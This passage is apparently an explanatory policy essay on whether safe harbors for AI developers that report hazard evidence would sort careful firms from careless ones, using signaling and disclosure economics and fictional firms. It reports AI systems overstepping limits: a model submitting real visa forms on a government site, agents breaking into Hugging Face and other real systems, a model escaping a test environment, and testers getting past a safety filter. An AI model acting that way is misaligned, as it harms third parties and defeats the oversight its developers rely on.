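# Whether safe harbors for AI developers that share hazard evidence would select careful developers

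## What is a safe harbor for hazard evidence, and what is it meant to do?

A safe harbor is a rule that removes or limits a legal consequence for a firm that meets stated conditions. Environmental and financial regulation have established examples, and since about 2024 researchers and officials have discussed one for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. It would protect a developer from some of the legal consequences of telling the government about dangers it finds in its own models.

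Governments might want this bargain because it could give them information they lack. It could also help them tell which developers take safety seriously, provided that careful firms accept the offer and careless firms turn it down. The second aim is more ambitious, because a firm might join for the good publicity and change nothing.

The term "safe harbor" has other uses in AI policy. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks developers to protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Existing safe harbors, which *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes, similarly protect people who report software flaws. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a US Commerce Department report, mentions a safe harbor for companies that share safety information with one another. The main legal worry about that kind of sharing is antitrust law.

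### A danger that only the developer can see

Larkfield is a fictional AI developer. Three weeks before it plans to release a new model, its testers discover that the model can find an unknown flaw in the software that runs pumps at water-treatment plants and write a working attack. A safety filter blocks most requests for this kind of help, but the testers get past it about once in forty tries. Nobody outside the company knows about the model's ability or the filter's weakness.

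Hazard evidence is what a developer knows about dangers in its own models that outsiders cannot easily see. The test logs, the one-in-forty figure and the testers' notes are examples, as are incidents and near misses. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists information developers could report, including safety test results, harms that happened or almost happened, and signs that a model can deceive people or help to develop weapons.

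A developer often learns of a model's capabilities before outsiders do, and more fully, as *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, points out. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), developers deliberately released most of the information that circulates about their practices, whether by choice, by industry custom or under a legal requirement.

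A real case came to light in October 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had given a model under test a practice copy of a US government form to fill out. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them. Although the forms had reached a government website, it was Anthropic that reported the episode to the government, along with several other unintended actions by its models.

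The law requires AI developers to share only some hazard evidence. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that US law imposes no broad duty on AI companies to tell the public about dangerous model behavior before it causes concrete harm. California, New York and the European Union have incident reporting rules, but these have gaps. When AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, California officials said the incident fell short of the state's threshold for a mandatory report. GovAI, a research center on AI governance, uses that case in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* to argue that current rules do not reliably bring incidents to light. The public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that the agents had breached, and AI firms' own announcements.

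### What a report costs the firm that makes it

Larkfield now has to decide whether to tell anyone. Kolt and colleagues describe why a firm in its position might hesitate: trade secrets could reach competitors, the news could hurt its reputation, and the report could add to its legal exposure. Rivals that kept quiet would face none of these risks.

A firm's disclosure penalty is the lawsuits, investigations and bad press it suffers because it reported a hazard. It excludes any it would have faced anyway. If criminals later use Larkfield's model against a water plant, the victims may sue whether or not the company filed a report, but a report adds a dated document showing that the company knew of the hazard. Silence is also risky, since an employee may talk or an outside tester may find the same flaw, but those risks are uncertain, while the disclosure penalty starts at once.

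Worse, Larkfield might never run the test. A company that has not looked for a dangerous capability has nothing to report and no awkward document in its files. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal obligation to disclose test results could deter some developers from testing rigorously. Some tests are also legally risky in themselves, because a tester who gets a model to work out classified facts about nuclear weapons could break secrecy law merely by confirming the danger.

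After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents at once and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Such threats make silence dangerous, but they do not establish what will happen to a firm that speaks up.

### Forms of protection, and what each leaves exposed

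Reduced regulatory penalties have the clearest precedent. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of auditing for AI, describes the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1995 Audit Policy, which lowers or drops civil penalties for violations that a facility finds in its own audits and voluntarily discloses. Larkfield would probably gain less from such a rule than a polluter does. A factory that reports an illegal discharge has broken a rule and can be spared a fine, but a developer that reports a dangerous capability in an unreleased model may not have broken any rule. Larkfield's lawyers worry more about a lawsuit two years from now, or about an attorney general in another state, and leniency from one agency wouldn't protect the company from either.

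Immunity from civil suits would directly address that worry. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed that developers could opt in to certification by private bodies under government oversight. In exchange, they would be protected from tort liability (the duty to pay for harm wrongfully done to others) when a customer misuses the model. That would help Larkfield if a customer used its model to attack a water plant. It would not obviously cover a model that acts without anyone's instruction, as Anthropic's did with the visa forms. Regulators and prosecutors could still act against the developer.

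Immunity also shifts losses to others. The operator of the damaged water plant would have to bear the loss or try to recover it from the attacker. This is one reason Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) are cautious about immunity in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They think a shield is most justified where users knowingly misuse a model in ways that best practice could not plausibly have prevented. They argue that a broad shield in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

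A bar on using the report as evidence is narrower than immunity. The plant's operator could sue Larkfield but could not use the company's report in court. The aim is to leave the firm no worse off for having reported, without excusing it for the harm. If the bar covers only the report, the operator's lawyers can still ask for the test logs and question the testers under oath, and they will know where to look if they have seen the report. If it also covers the underlying facts, a firm could keep damaging evidence out of court by reporting it, which brings the rule close to immunity.

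Confidentiality keeps the report from the public but leaves the agency that receives it free to act. *The Law of Stop* notes that California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and both states impose civil penalties for failing to report. For Larkfield, confidentiality reduces bad press but gives no protection against the regulator. Kolt and colleagues point out that even anonymity may fail, because a reader can sometimes guess which developer wrote a report from the tests it describes. Confidentiality also matters for sorting. Customers, insurers and investors cannot tell who has reported what, so only the agency can compare firms.

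A single statute could combine several of these forms, and proposals so far differ mainly in which ones they include. The RISE Act, a Senate bill covered by VentureBeat, would limit civil liability in exchange for transparency. The White House task force urged agencies in November 2026 to limit regulatory liability for firms that report incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's site.

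### Where the AI proposals came from

Kolt and colleagues sketched two routes to better reporting. On the voluntary route, developers would pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they took part in good faith. The safe harbor belongs to the regulatory route, since only the law can waive a legal consequence. They suggested modeling it on environmental and financial regulation, and described it as protection from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". That wording could cover only the extra liability that a report creates, or also liability for the hazard that the report describes. They paired the safe harbor with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and suggested that independent auditors could help detect it.

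NTIA raised the same possibility in 2024, when it asked what safe harbors the government should consider for organizations that disclose adverse incidents. Few commenters addressed the subject, and some of those who did doubted that AI companies should have any protection from liability for harms their systems cause. Protection for researchers had more support.

Another proposal from 2024 borrowed coordinated disclosure from cybersecurity, where people who find a software flaw commonly tell those who can fix it before telling the public. The proposal applied this practice to dual-use capabilities, which could serve attackers or defenders. A government office would receive evidence of such a capability and pass it to the agencies best placed to respond. Larkfield's report would go to the people who protect water systems, who could start on repairs before anyone else knew of the flaw. Developers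 would get protection against regulatory liability, leaked trade secrets and damage to their reputation. The proposal modeled this protection on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that share information about cyber threats.

That proposal also identified a drafting problem. If the law is vague about which capabilities count, firms may flood the office with trivial reports to avoid a penalty for leaving something out, or they may withhold reports that they fear won't be protected.

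By January 2026 the idea had a fairly settled description. According to the glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing*, firms that discover violations through systematic auditing, disclose them promptly and correct them can receive reduced penalties or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. This is very close to the environmental model. However, Brundage and colleagues recommend a safe harbor for auditors and researchers, not for developers.

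### Getting information out, and telling firms apart

These proposals mostly aimed to elicit information. Kolt and colleagues wanted reporting to raise awareness of risks, improve safety practices across the industry and help policymakers anticipate developments. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) makes a similar case for reports after release, which can uncover risks that earlier audits missed. Judged by this aim, the safe harbor works if Larkfield reports the flaw and the water agencies fix it, whether or not anyone forms an opinion of Larkfield.

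A separate aim is to sort careful developers from careless ones. Larkfield is careful, meaning that it puts real effort into finding and fixing dangers. Oakmere, a second fictional company whose model is about as capable, is careless and makes no such effort. Outsiders cannot observe this difference directly, and the two companies publish similar safety policies. Screening means designing the offer so that Larkfield accepts it and Oakmere declines. Outsiders could then learn from membership what they cannot learn from the policies. Ball's opt-in certificate comes closer to this than the reporting proposals do, because a firm can show a certificate to customers.

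Screening fails when both companies join, because membership then doesn't show which one is careful. Economists call this pooling. It is most likely to happen through empty joining, where Oakmere signs up, appoints a reporting officer and files its forms on time, but tests its models no more than before. It gets the legal protection and the good press for doing some paperwork.

To keep Oakmere out, the program needs an asymmetric cost, a condition of membership that costs a careless firm more than a careful one. Suppose members must run a demanding set of tests before every release. Larkfield already runs most of them, while Oakmere would have to hire a team and delay its products. But the condition costs Oakmere little if it can falsely claim to have run the tests. So the program also needs verification, in which someone other than the developer checks that the developer's reports are true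 and that it did the safety work.

The detection rate is the chance that checks catch an empty joiner, and the false-flag rate is the chance that they wrongly fault a compliant firm. If inspectors would catch sixty of every hundred empty joiners and wrongly fault five of every hundred compliant firms, the rates are 60 percent and 5 percent. A regulator would have to estimate these rates, because the handful of companies at the frontier is too few to establish them by counting.

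A firm that fails a check has to face a penalty, and the obvious one is losing the safe harbor's protection. Revocation can apply only to future reports, or it can also cover reports already filed. Covering past reports is a stronger deterrent to firms that join for the protection without sharing useful evidence. But it also gives Larkfield, which has filed the most candid reports and could still be wrongly faulted, a reason to write less down.

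The two aims can conflict. A program meant to elicit information should have as many members as possible, and Oakmere's dangers may be the ones the government most needs to hear about. Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to undergo rigorous assessment, "not merely the most safety-conscious". If every developer joined and reported honestly, the government would get all the hazard evidence they had, but membership would not show which of them were careful.

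## When would only careful developers join?

The government cannot write separate terms for Larkfield and Oakmere, so a single offer has to leave Larkfield better off if it joins and Oakmere worse off if it does. Economists worked out in the 1970s how one set of terms can do that.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), explaining that year's Nobel prize in economics, described signaling alongside screening. In signaling, the party with private information takes a visible and costly action to prove it, as when managers pay dividends despite the extra tax to show that their firm is profitable. A safe harbor is screening, because the government writes the terms. If membership is public, Larkfield can also use it as a signal to its customers, and the same arithmetic applies.

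### Diplomas and insurance policies

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot see how productive applicants are before hiring them. In Spence's numerical example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Schooling makes neither group more productive, but each unit of it costs the less productive workers 1 in money and effort and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units then raises a worker's pay by 1. It would cost a less productive worker 1.5 and a more productive worker 0.75, so only the more productive workers get it. Employers find that the workers with schooling do produce more, so they keep paying those workers more.

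Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has this effect. Below 1 everybody gets the diploma, and above 2 nobody does. Spence concluded that a signal cannot be used to tell people apart unless it is less of a burden for the better ones, so a safe harbor needs conditions that burden careful developers less than careless ones. Even then, it may fail if the available options are too far apart. If schooling came only in blocks of one unit or three, one would be too little to keep the less productive workers out and three would be too much for anyone. A legislature that could offer only token confidentiality or complete immunity might have a similar problem.

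Spence also found that a job requirement can persist while conveying no information. If employers assume that anyone without a certain short course is unproductive, every applicant takes it, and employers can't use it to tell applicants apart. The same could happen to an AI safe harbor if investors came to regard every developer outside it as careless. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) applies Spence's condition to companies' environmental claims. It contrasts closing a coal boiler, which is expensive and which outsiders can check, with endorsing a voluntary framework, which costs little however much the firm pollutes. Joining a safe harbor that required only a reporting officer and some forms would be like endorsing the framework.

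*Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) models insurers that cannot tell safe customers from risky ones. If the model has a stable outcome, risky customers buy full cover at a high price, while safe customers buy partial cover at a lower price per dollar insured. Risky customers could buy the cheaper policy too, but they choose full cover because they are more likely to need it.

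Legal protection is a kind of insurance against lawsuits, so, as in the model, the firm that expects the most lawsuits has the most reason to want a safe harbor. Safe harbors differ from the model in another respect. Rothschild and Stiglitz found that a policy bought by both safe and risky customers cannot last, because a rival insurer can lure away the safe ones with slightly less cover at a better price. A government has no such rival, so competition would not break up a safe harbor that both Larkfield and Oakmere had joined.

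### Four kinds of cost for an AI firm

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the concept of costly signals to AI. It covers both governments and companies, and one of its three case studies concerns how private firms develop and release language models. The report uses a classification from the political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which distinguishes costs by whether the sender incurs them now or later and by whether the amount depends on what the sender does afterwards.

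A sender ties its hands when it makes a promise and will be penalized later only if it breaks it. CSET's examples include a public commitment to test and evaluate AI models, where a firm that breaks its promise damages its reputation. Such a commitment sorts careful developers from careless ones only if the loss of reputation is larger than the gain from breaking the promise.

Anthropic's experience suggests that the prospect of losing trust may not be enough to hold a developer to its safety commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, committed it to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic (2026) released a third version in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions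 to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped the pledge in favor of more flexible responses, and that one executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The change reduced trust in Anthropic and also in other developers. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any lab's safety commitments worthless.

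A firm pays sunk costs at the start, whatever happens later. CSET's examples are registration requirements and large investments in testing facilities. A registration fee costs Larkfield and Oakmere the same. A testing laboratory would separate them better, because Larkfield wants one anyway and Oakmere would be buying something it has no plans to use. A firm also has to pay installment costs whatever it does, but it pays them in the future. CSET's examples are continuing verification of AI systems and tools that account for the use of chips in data centers.

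Both have a weakness that Patell and Guest (2026) identified in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does, so it will accept any fixed burden that the restrained state would accept, and then wait. The stakes for an AI developer are far smaller. But if Oakmere values legal protection more than Larkfield does, any flat fee high enough to keep Oakmere out would also keep Larkfield out.

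A sender pays reducible costs up front and can recover them through its later conduct. CSET's example is investing in more interpretable AI models, whose workings people can inspect. A developer that uses this interpretability to find faults earns back some of the money. Patell and Guest suggest escrow, where a party hands over assets and gets them back if it keeps its commitment. The refundable deposit that Kolt and colleagues proposed for AI developers works the same way.

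Quek tested how convincing the four kinds of cost are in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Each participant read about a country that threatened war over a territory and had incurred, or would incur, a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. These results show what an audience believes, but they cannot show whether the sender deserved to be believed. This limitation matters for safe harbors because a careless developer would look for a low-cost signal that persuades people.

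### A worked example

The numbers that follow are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for any real developer, and only their relative sizes matter.

Suppose the protection is worth 100 to each firm. Real compliance, meaning running the required safety tests and reporting the results, would cost Larkfield 40 and Oakmere 150. Empty joining would cost either firm 5. The detection rate is *p* and the false-flag rate is *q*. A firm that the inspectors flag loses the protection and pays a penalty *L*, such as a fine or a forfeited deposit.

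Oakmere gets nothing if it stays out. If it complied for real it would gain 100 and spend 150, so it won't do that. Its temptation is to join emptily. It would spend 5 and keep protection worth 100 unless the inspectors caught it, in which case it would lose the 100 and pay *L*. On average that is worth

95 − (100 + *L*)*p*.

With no penalty beyond losing the protection, *L* is zero and the expression is negative only when *p* is above 95 percent. If the inspectors catch Oakmere, it ends up worse off only by the cost of the paperwork. A penalty of 300 changes the expression to 95 − 400*p*, and a detection rate of about 24 percent is enough to keep Oakmere out. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which studies AI agents that may misreport their actions to an auditor, derives a condition of similar form, which also implies that checks can deter without being perfect.

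The penalty also threatens Larkfield, which could comply fully and still be falsely flagged. Its average gain from honest membership is 100 − 40 − 400*q*, or 60 − 400*q*, so it joins only if the false-flag rate is under 15 percent. Without the penalty, it would have tolerated a rate of up to 60 percent. A more severe penalty can make up for inspectors who miss a lot, but it also makes false flags more damaging. Raising *L* to 900 would let the government manage with a detection rate of just under 10 percent, but Larkfield would then leave unless the false-flag rate was below 6 percent.

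Larkfield could also join emptily and save 35. With *L* at 300, joining honestly is better for Larkfield only if 60 − 400*q* is greater than 95 − 400*p*, so *p* must exceed *q* by more than 8.75 percentage points. Any program that keeps Oakmere out and Larkfield in meets this condition. The condition matters when the checks are weak. At a detection rate of 10 percent and a false-flag rate of 5 percent, both Oakmere and Larkfield join emptily, because the inspectors do too little to distinguish real work from paperwork. Larkfield might keep up whatever testing it did for its own reasons, but the program would give it no reason to do more.

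The table shows average gains in a program that works, with a detection rate of 30 percent, a false-flag rate of 5 percent and a penalty of 300.

| | Comply for real | Join emptily | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield (careful) | 40 | −25 | 0 |
| Oakmere (careless) | −70 | −25 | 0 |

### If the careless firm wants protection more

The two firms would probably not value the protection equally. Oakmere tests less, so it can expect more accidents and lawsuits, and the protection might be worth 140 to it. Real compliance would still cost more than that, at 150. Empty joining would now be worth 135 − 440*p*, which raises the detection rate needed to deter it from about 24 percent to about 31 percent. The program in the table has a detection rate of 30 percent, so it would narrowly fail to deter Oakmere, which would expect to gain 3 by faking compliance.

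By the same reasoning, protection is worth less to Larkfield. If Larkfield expects few lawsuits and values protection at 60, it gains 20 − 360*q* from honest membership and will not accept a false-flag rate above about 5.6 percent. If it values protection at 35, less than the 40 it spends on compliance, it stays out however accurate the inspectors are. Oakmere still values protection at 140 and would join a program with a detection rate of 25 percent. With Larkfield out and Oakmere in, membership would identify the careless firm. This is adverse selection. In the Royal Swedish Academy's example, sellers of bad used cars crowd out sellers of good ones.

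The gap between the two values depends on what the law protects against. Immunity from lawsuits over harm is worth most to the firm most likely to cause harm, but protection from the disclosure penalty alone is worth little to a firm that runs no tests and has nothing to disclose. This narrower safe harbor should therefore attract Oakmere less, though Oakmere might still join for the good press.

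### When a generous program changes conduct instead

Now suppose the protection is worth 200 to both firms, with the penalty still 300, and that the inspectors never fault a compliant firm. Real compliance leaves Oakmere with 200 − 150, a gain of 50. It will always join, because it has at least one way of joining that beats staying out. What remains open is whether it will do the work. Faking is worth 195 − 500*p*, which is more than 50 as long as the detection rate is below 29 percent. Below that rate Oakmere fakes, and above it Oakmere complies. (With a false-flag rate of 5 percent the dividing line would be 34 percent, because false flags make honest membership less attractive.)

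If the detection rate is 40 percent, then, both firms join and run the tests. That is pooling, but Oakmere now tests its models, whereas it stayed out and did no testing when the protection was worth 100. Spence noticed the same effect in schooling. If education is productive enough compared with its cost, everyone invests heavily in it, and it may stop working as a signal. With accurate inspectors, the example separates the two firms only while the protection is worth between 40 and 150. Below 40, Larkfield has no reason to join and comply, and above 150, joining and complying is worthwhile for Oakmere as well.

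Sorting careful firms from careless ones is therefore different from changing how firms behave. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies only behavior, using a model of a company that provides an AI model and the businesses that build products on it. It finds that audits and fines raise investment in safety but reduce profits from adopting the technology, while subsidies raise both at public expense. None of these policies requires the regulator to know which firms are careful, and the paper leaves differences among firms to future work.

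An agency that wants to use membership to decide whom to inspect, or whose models to buy, needs a program that only careful developers join. If it mainly wants dangerous models tested before release, it should prefer the program that Oakmere joins and obeys, because a program Oakmere stays out of doesn't change how Oakmere tests.

The agency could not tell from enrollment figures whether Oakmere was running its tests. Both firms join the generous program whether the detection rate is 40 percent or 20 percent, but Oakmere runs its tests at 40 percent and only pretends to at 20 percent. The agency would have to inspect the work itself to tell the difference.

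### Developers differ in more ways than care

The example treats each firm's level of care as fixed and assumes that care alone determines the cost of compliance. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) criticize the models of Spence and of Rothschild and Stiglitz for similarly assuming that people differ along only one dimension, despite evidence that private information has several. AI developers differ in size as well as care. Suppose that compliance costs a rich but careless company 60, because it can easily hire a testing team, and costs a careful start-up 120, because it has no staff to spare. If protection is worth 100 and inspectors are accurate, the rich company joins and the start-up stays out, so membership indicates more about a firm's budget than about its attitude to danger.

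A firm's character can also change. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem: a signal that would be credible if a party's aims were fixed may not be credible if its leaders, or their aims, can change. Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment could be read this way, though a simpler reading is that its aims stayed the same and keeping the promise became more expensive as competitors sped up. In the example, a race could raise Larkfield's cost of compliance from 40 to 110, and it would then be cheaper for the company to leave or fake compliance, even if it had joined in good faith. Membership is evidence about the period when the firm last had a good reason to comply, so it goes out of date.

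### Few firms, meeting repeatedly

Spence assumed many job seekers, each of whom enters the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. The employer hires one group after another, learns how productive they are and corrects its beliefs. In frontier AI, by contrast, a handful of developers deal with the same officials at every release, so they could build such reputations. Serious accidents are also rare enough that years might pass before anyone learned whether the safe harbor's members were more careful. A government that set the terms badly would therefore have little experience to help it correct them.

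There are so few firms that customers would notice if Larkfield joined and Oakmere did not, and they may conclude that Oakmere has something to hide. Suppose that suspicion costs Oakmere 30. Oakmere would then do better by joining and faking the work than by staying out until the detection rate passes about 31 percent, even though the protection is worth only 100. If the suspicion costs more than 50, Oakmere will join for certain, and it will do the real work only if the detection rate is above about 36 percent. A program that became known for separating careful firms from careless ones in its first year could therefore attract the careless firm the following year.

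Repeated dealings also add to the penalty for faking without any new law, because a developer that inspectors catch loses credibility with people it will need again. Repeated checks also make detection more likely. Suppose the 100 stands for three years of protection, the other costs are three-year totals too, and a single flag forfeits everything. A yearly detection rate of only 10 percent then gives a 27 percent chance of catching an empty joiner by the end, which is enough to deter Oakmere in the basic example. False flags also become more likely, and a yearly rate of 5 percent becomes 14 percent over the three years, just inside Larkfield's limit of 15. Both calculations assume that each year's check is independent of the last. If the same trick fools the inspectors every time, three inspections are no more likely to catch the developer than one.

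Patience can also favor the careless firm. Oakmere might comply for a few years while the tests are cheap and the stakes are low, then start faking when it has a dangerous and very profitable model to release. Patell and Guest attribute the same strategy to an aggressive state, which shows restraint until it is strong enough not to need it.

### Costs that outsiders cannot see

The government needs a fair idea of what compliance and protection are worth to each firm in order to choose *L*, or to know whether the protection falls within the range where only careful developers would join. It would have to guess these values, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that companies may think about the costs of a signal differently from governments.

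Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model in 2026 shows how hard it is to guess from a developer's actions how careful it is. When the company announced Claude Mythos Preview that spring, it said the model's hacking abilities made it too dangerous for public release. Holding back a finished product looks like an expensive signal of care. Ball, in remarks that Willison (2026) quoted in June, argued that a frontier model earns good margins only until competitors catch up, so each week of delay shortens the time a developer has to recover its costs. But *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* pointed to another obstacle to release. By Anthropic's own account, the model was very expensive to run, and the company was working to make it more efficient first. A firm gives up much less by withholding a product that few customers could afford.

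The wait was also short. In June Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that it had the same underlying model, with safeguards that passed riskier requests to a weaker one. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathized with cynics who regard the company's warnings as marketing. The facts fit both a careful developer that spent two months building safeguards and a company that used a delay it needed anyway for publicity. An outsider without access to Anthropic's accounts can't determine how much of the delay was a sacrifice.

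AI also makes care easier to fake. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) argues that signaling works only through behavior that leaves those who fake it worse off overall, and that AI can weaken such proofs by making thinking easier. A long and thoughtful safety report used to be some evidence that people had spent weeks on the problem, but a model can now write one in minutes. In the example, reducing the cost of empty joining from 5 to 1 would raise the detection rate needed to deter Oakmere by only one percentage point. The greater danger is that the detection rate itself falls, because inspectors who read only the reports can no longer tell who did the work.

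The same tools could make honest testing cheaper. If AI agents ran most of the required tests and the cost of compliance for Oakmere, the careless firm, fell from 150 to 90, it would join for protection worth 100. With accurate inspectors, it would also test honestly at any detection rate above about 21 percent. A program that at first attracted only the careful firm would then attract both, even if its rules stayed the same.

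## Does reporting a hazard show that a developer is careful?

Officials cannot see how much a developer spends on safety, but they can see what it reports. When Larkfield tells them that its model can attack water pumps, they might conclude that it tests its models thoroughly, or that it builds dangerous ones. A firm that searches harder finds more hazards, so a long list can come from diligence, a dangerous product or both.

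A developer that searches its records for hazards can look worse than one that never does, as Anthropic's review of its own records in 2026 shows. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems. SecurityWeek reported that the scan had missed a batch of transcripts. When Anthropic searched that batch in August, it found a fourth case, from January.

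### Two hundred developers

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 careful developers and 100 careless ones. A careful developer's model has a serious hazard with probability 0.3, and the developer finds it 80 percent of the time. A careless developer's model has one with probability 0.6, and the developer finds it 20 percent of the time. Assume for now that every developer reports any hazard it finds.

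| | Hazard found and reported | Hazard missed | No hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 careful developers | 24 | 6 | 70 |
| 100 careless developers | 12 | 48 | 40 |

Officials receive 36 reports, 24 of them from careful firms, so the chance that a given report came from a careful firm is two-thirds. A report is therefore useful but weak evidence of care, and its strength depends on how much better careful firms are at finding hazards. Careful firms are half as likely to have a hazard but four times as likely to find one, so they file twice as many reports. If careless firms found 40 percent of their hazards instead of 20 percent, they would also file 24 reports, and officials could not infer from a report whether the firm was careful.

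Officials can learn even less about how careful a firm is from its silence. Of the 164 firms that report nothing, 76 (46 percent) are careful. Among these silent firms, only 8 percent of the careful ones missed a hazard, compared with 55 percent of the careless ones, so officials would need to know how careful a firm was to judge whether its silence was reassuring.

Knowing who found a hazard first helps in judging whether the developer is careful. Careless firms account for 48 of the 54 hazards that developers miss. If outside researchers are equally likely to find any of these, a hazard they find before the developer does has only an 11 percent chance of belonging to a careful firm.

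Now suppose every careless firm files something trivial to look cooperative. Officials receive 100 reports from careless firms and 24 from careful ones, so the chance that a given report comes from a careful firm falls to about 19 percent. Even if officials could recognize and discard nine out of ten trivial reports, that chance would rise only to about 54 percent.

Developers would have plenty of trivial material to report. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of cases of problematic behavior by the companies' models. The cases varied in severity, and most had caused no known harm. A firm with thousands of such cases could file a harmless one every week and leave out the serious one, and officials who counted reports would still think well of it.

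### When silence gives a firm away

Economists have found conditions under which a firm cannot hide bad news by keeping quiet. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) study sellers who know how good their product is and can either prove it or say nothing, but cannot lie.

Suppose everyone knows that four developers have run the same test. Their hazard scores are 10, 20, 30 and 40, where 40 is the most dangerous. If none of them publishes its score, customers assume that each has the average score of 25. The developers with 10 and 20 are safer than that, so they publish. Customers can then work out that the other two average 35, so the developer with 30 publishes too. Customers can now infer that the last developer's score is 40, even though it hasn't published. Economists call this process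 unraveling.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) showed that disclosure can stop partway when outsiders don't know whether a firm has any evidence. Suppose there are many developers, the four scores (10, 20, 30 and 40) are equally common, and only half of the firms have run the test. Customers can't tell which half, and they expect an untested model to score 25 on average. Because a silent firm may have a bad score or no score, customers assume its model would score about 28. Firms with scores of 10 and 20 still publish, but those with 30 and 40 do better by staying silent, since customers can't distinguish them from firms that never tested.

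AI developers are usually in the position that Dye described. Oakmere, the careless company, can truthfully say that it has found nothing, and few outsiders know how little it looked. If Larkfield is known for its testing, it can't withhold its findings as easily, because observers would wonder why it had gone quiet. Oakmere would lose its excuse if a rule required every developer to run a named test and let outsiders confirm that it had done so.

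Unraveling also happens only if publishing does a firm little harm. If publication brought lawsuits and bad press as damaging as 12 extra points on the hazard score, only the firm with a score of 10 would publish, even if everyone knew that all four firms had run the test.

The firms in these models publish because their results are better than customers expected, but a hazard report alone contains only bad news. A full record of tests, including those that found nothing, would let a careful firm show how thoroughly it had searched for hazards. Anthropic's safety document for its Opus 5.5 model provides part of such a record. According to Mills, it reports that the model tried to escape a closed test environment in 1.5 percent of runs, in tests that the model could not complete without escaping. A rate is more useful than a count of incidents because it accounts for how much testing was done.

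### Lower penalties for firms that confess

Governments can also make reporting cheaper than silence. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how to do this without encouraging violations. Suppose a developer has broken a rule, the fine is $40 million and the government has a 25 percent chance of finding out. Keeping quiet costs the developer $10 million on average. If confessing reduces the fine to slightly under $10 million, the developer will confess. Breaking the rule still costs about $10 million, so it is hardly more attractive than before, and the government saves the expense of an investigation.

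A firm that confesses still pays a fine, and the amount depends on how likely the government was to discover the violation. If outsiders had a 1 percent chance of discovering it, the fine should be just under $400,000. If a victim is already investigating and the chance is 90 percent, the fine should be just under $36 million, and the firm deserves little credit for coming forward. The reduced fine also attracts any firm that knows it has broken a rule, careful or not, so accepting it is not evidence of care.

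Kaplow and Shavell assumed that firms know what they have done. In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) considered firms that must investigate to find out, and that may prefer not to if regulators can use the results against them. In the example of 200 developers, suppose that fear of penalties made careful firms search no harder than careless ones, so that they found only 20 percent of their hazards. They would then report 6 of their 30 hazards instead of 24, and a report would be twice as likely to come from a careless firm as from a careful one.

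Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed making the fine depend on how hard the firm had investigated. Regulators often cannot observe this, so the two suggested looking at how the violation came to light, whether the firm disclosed it and what it did to correct it. The same kinds of facts help in judging the AI incidents of 2026.

The disclosure penalty for those reports has to be measured against what would have happened if the firm had stayed silent. A lawsuit that is entirely about a firm's conduct can still be part of the penalty, if nobody would otherwise have known whom to sue. Repairs are not part of the penalty when the firm had reason to make them anyway. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic paused some training and cybersecurity tests after its models' unauthorized actions, and Anthropic would have had the same safety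 reasons to pause if it had told nobody.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

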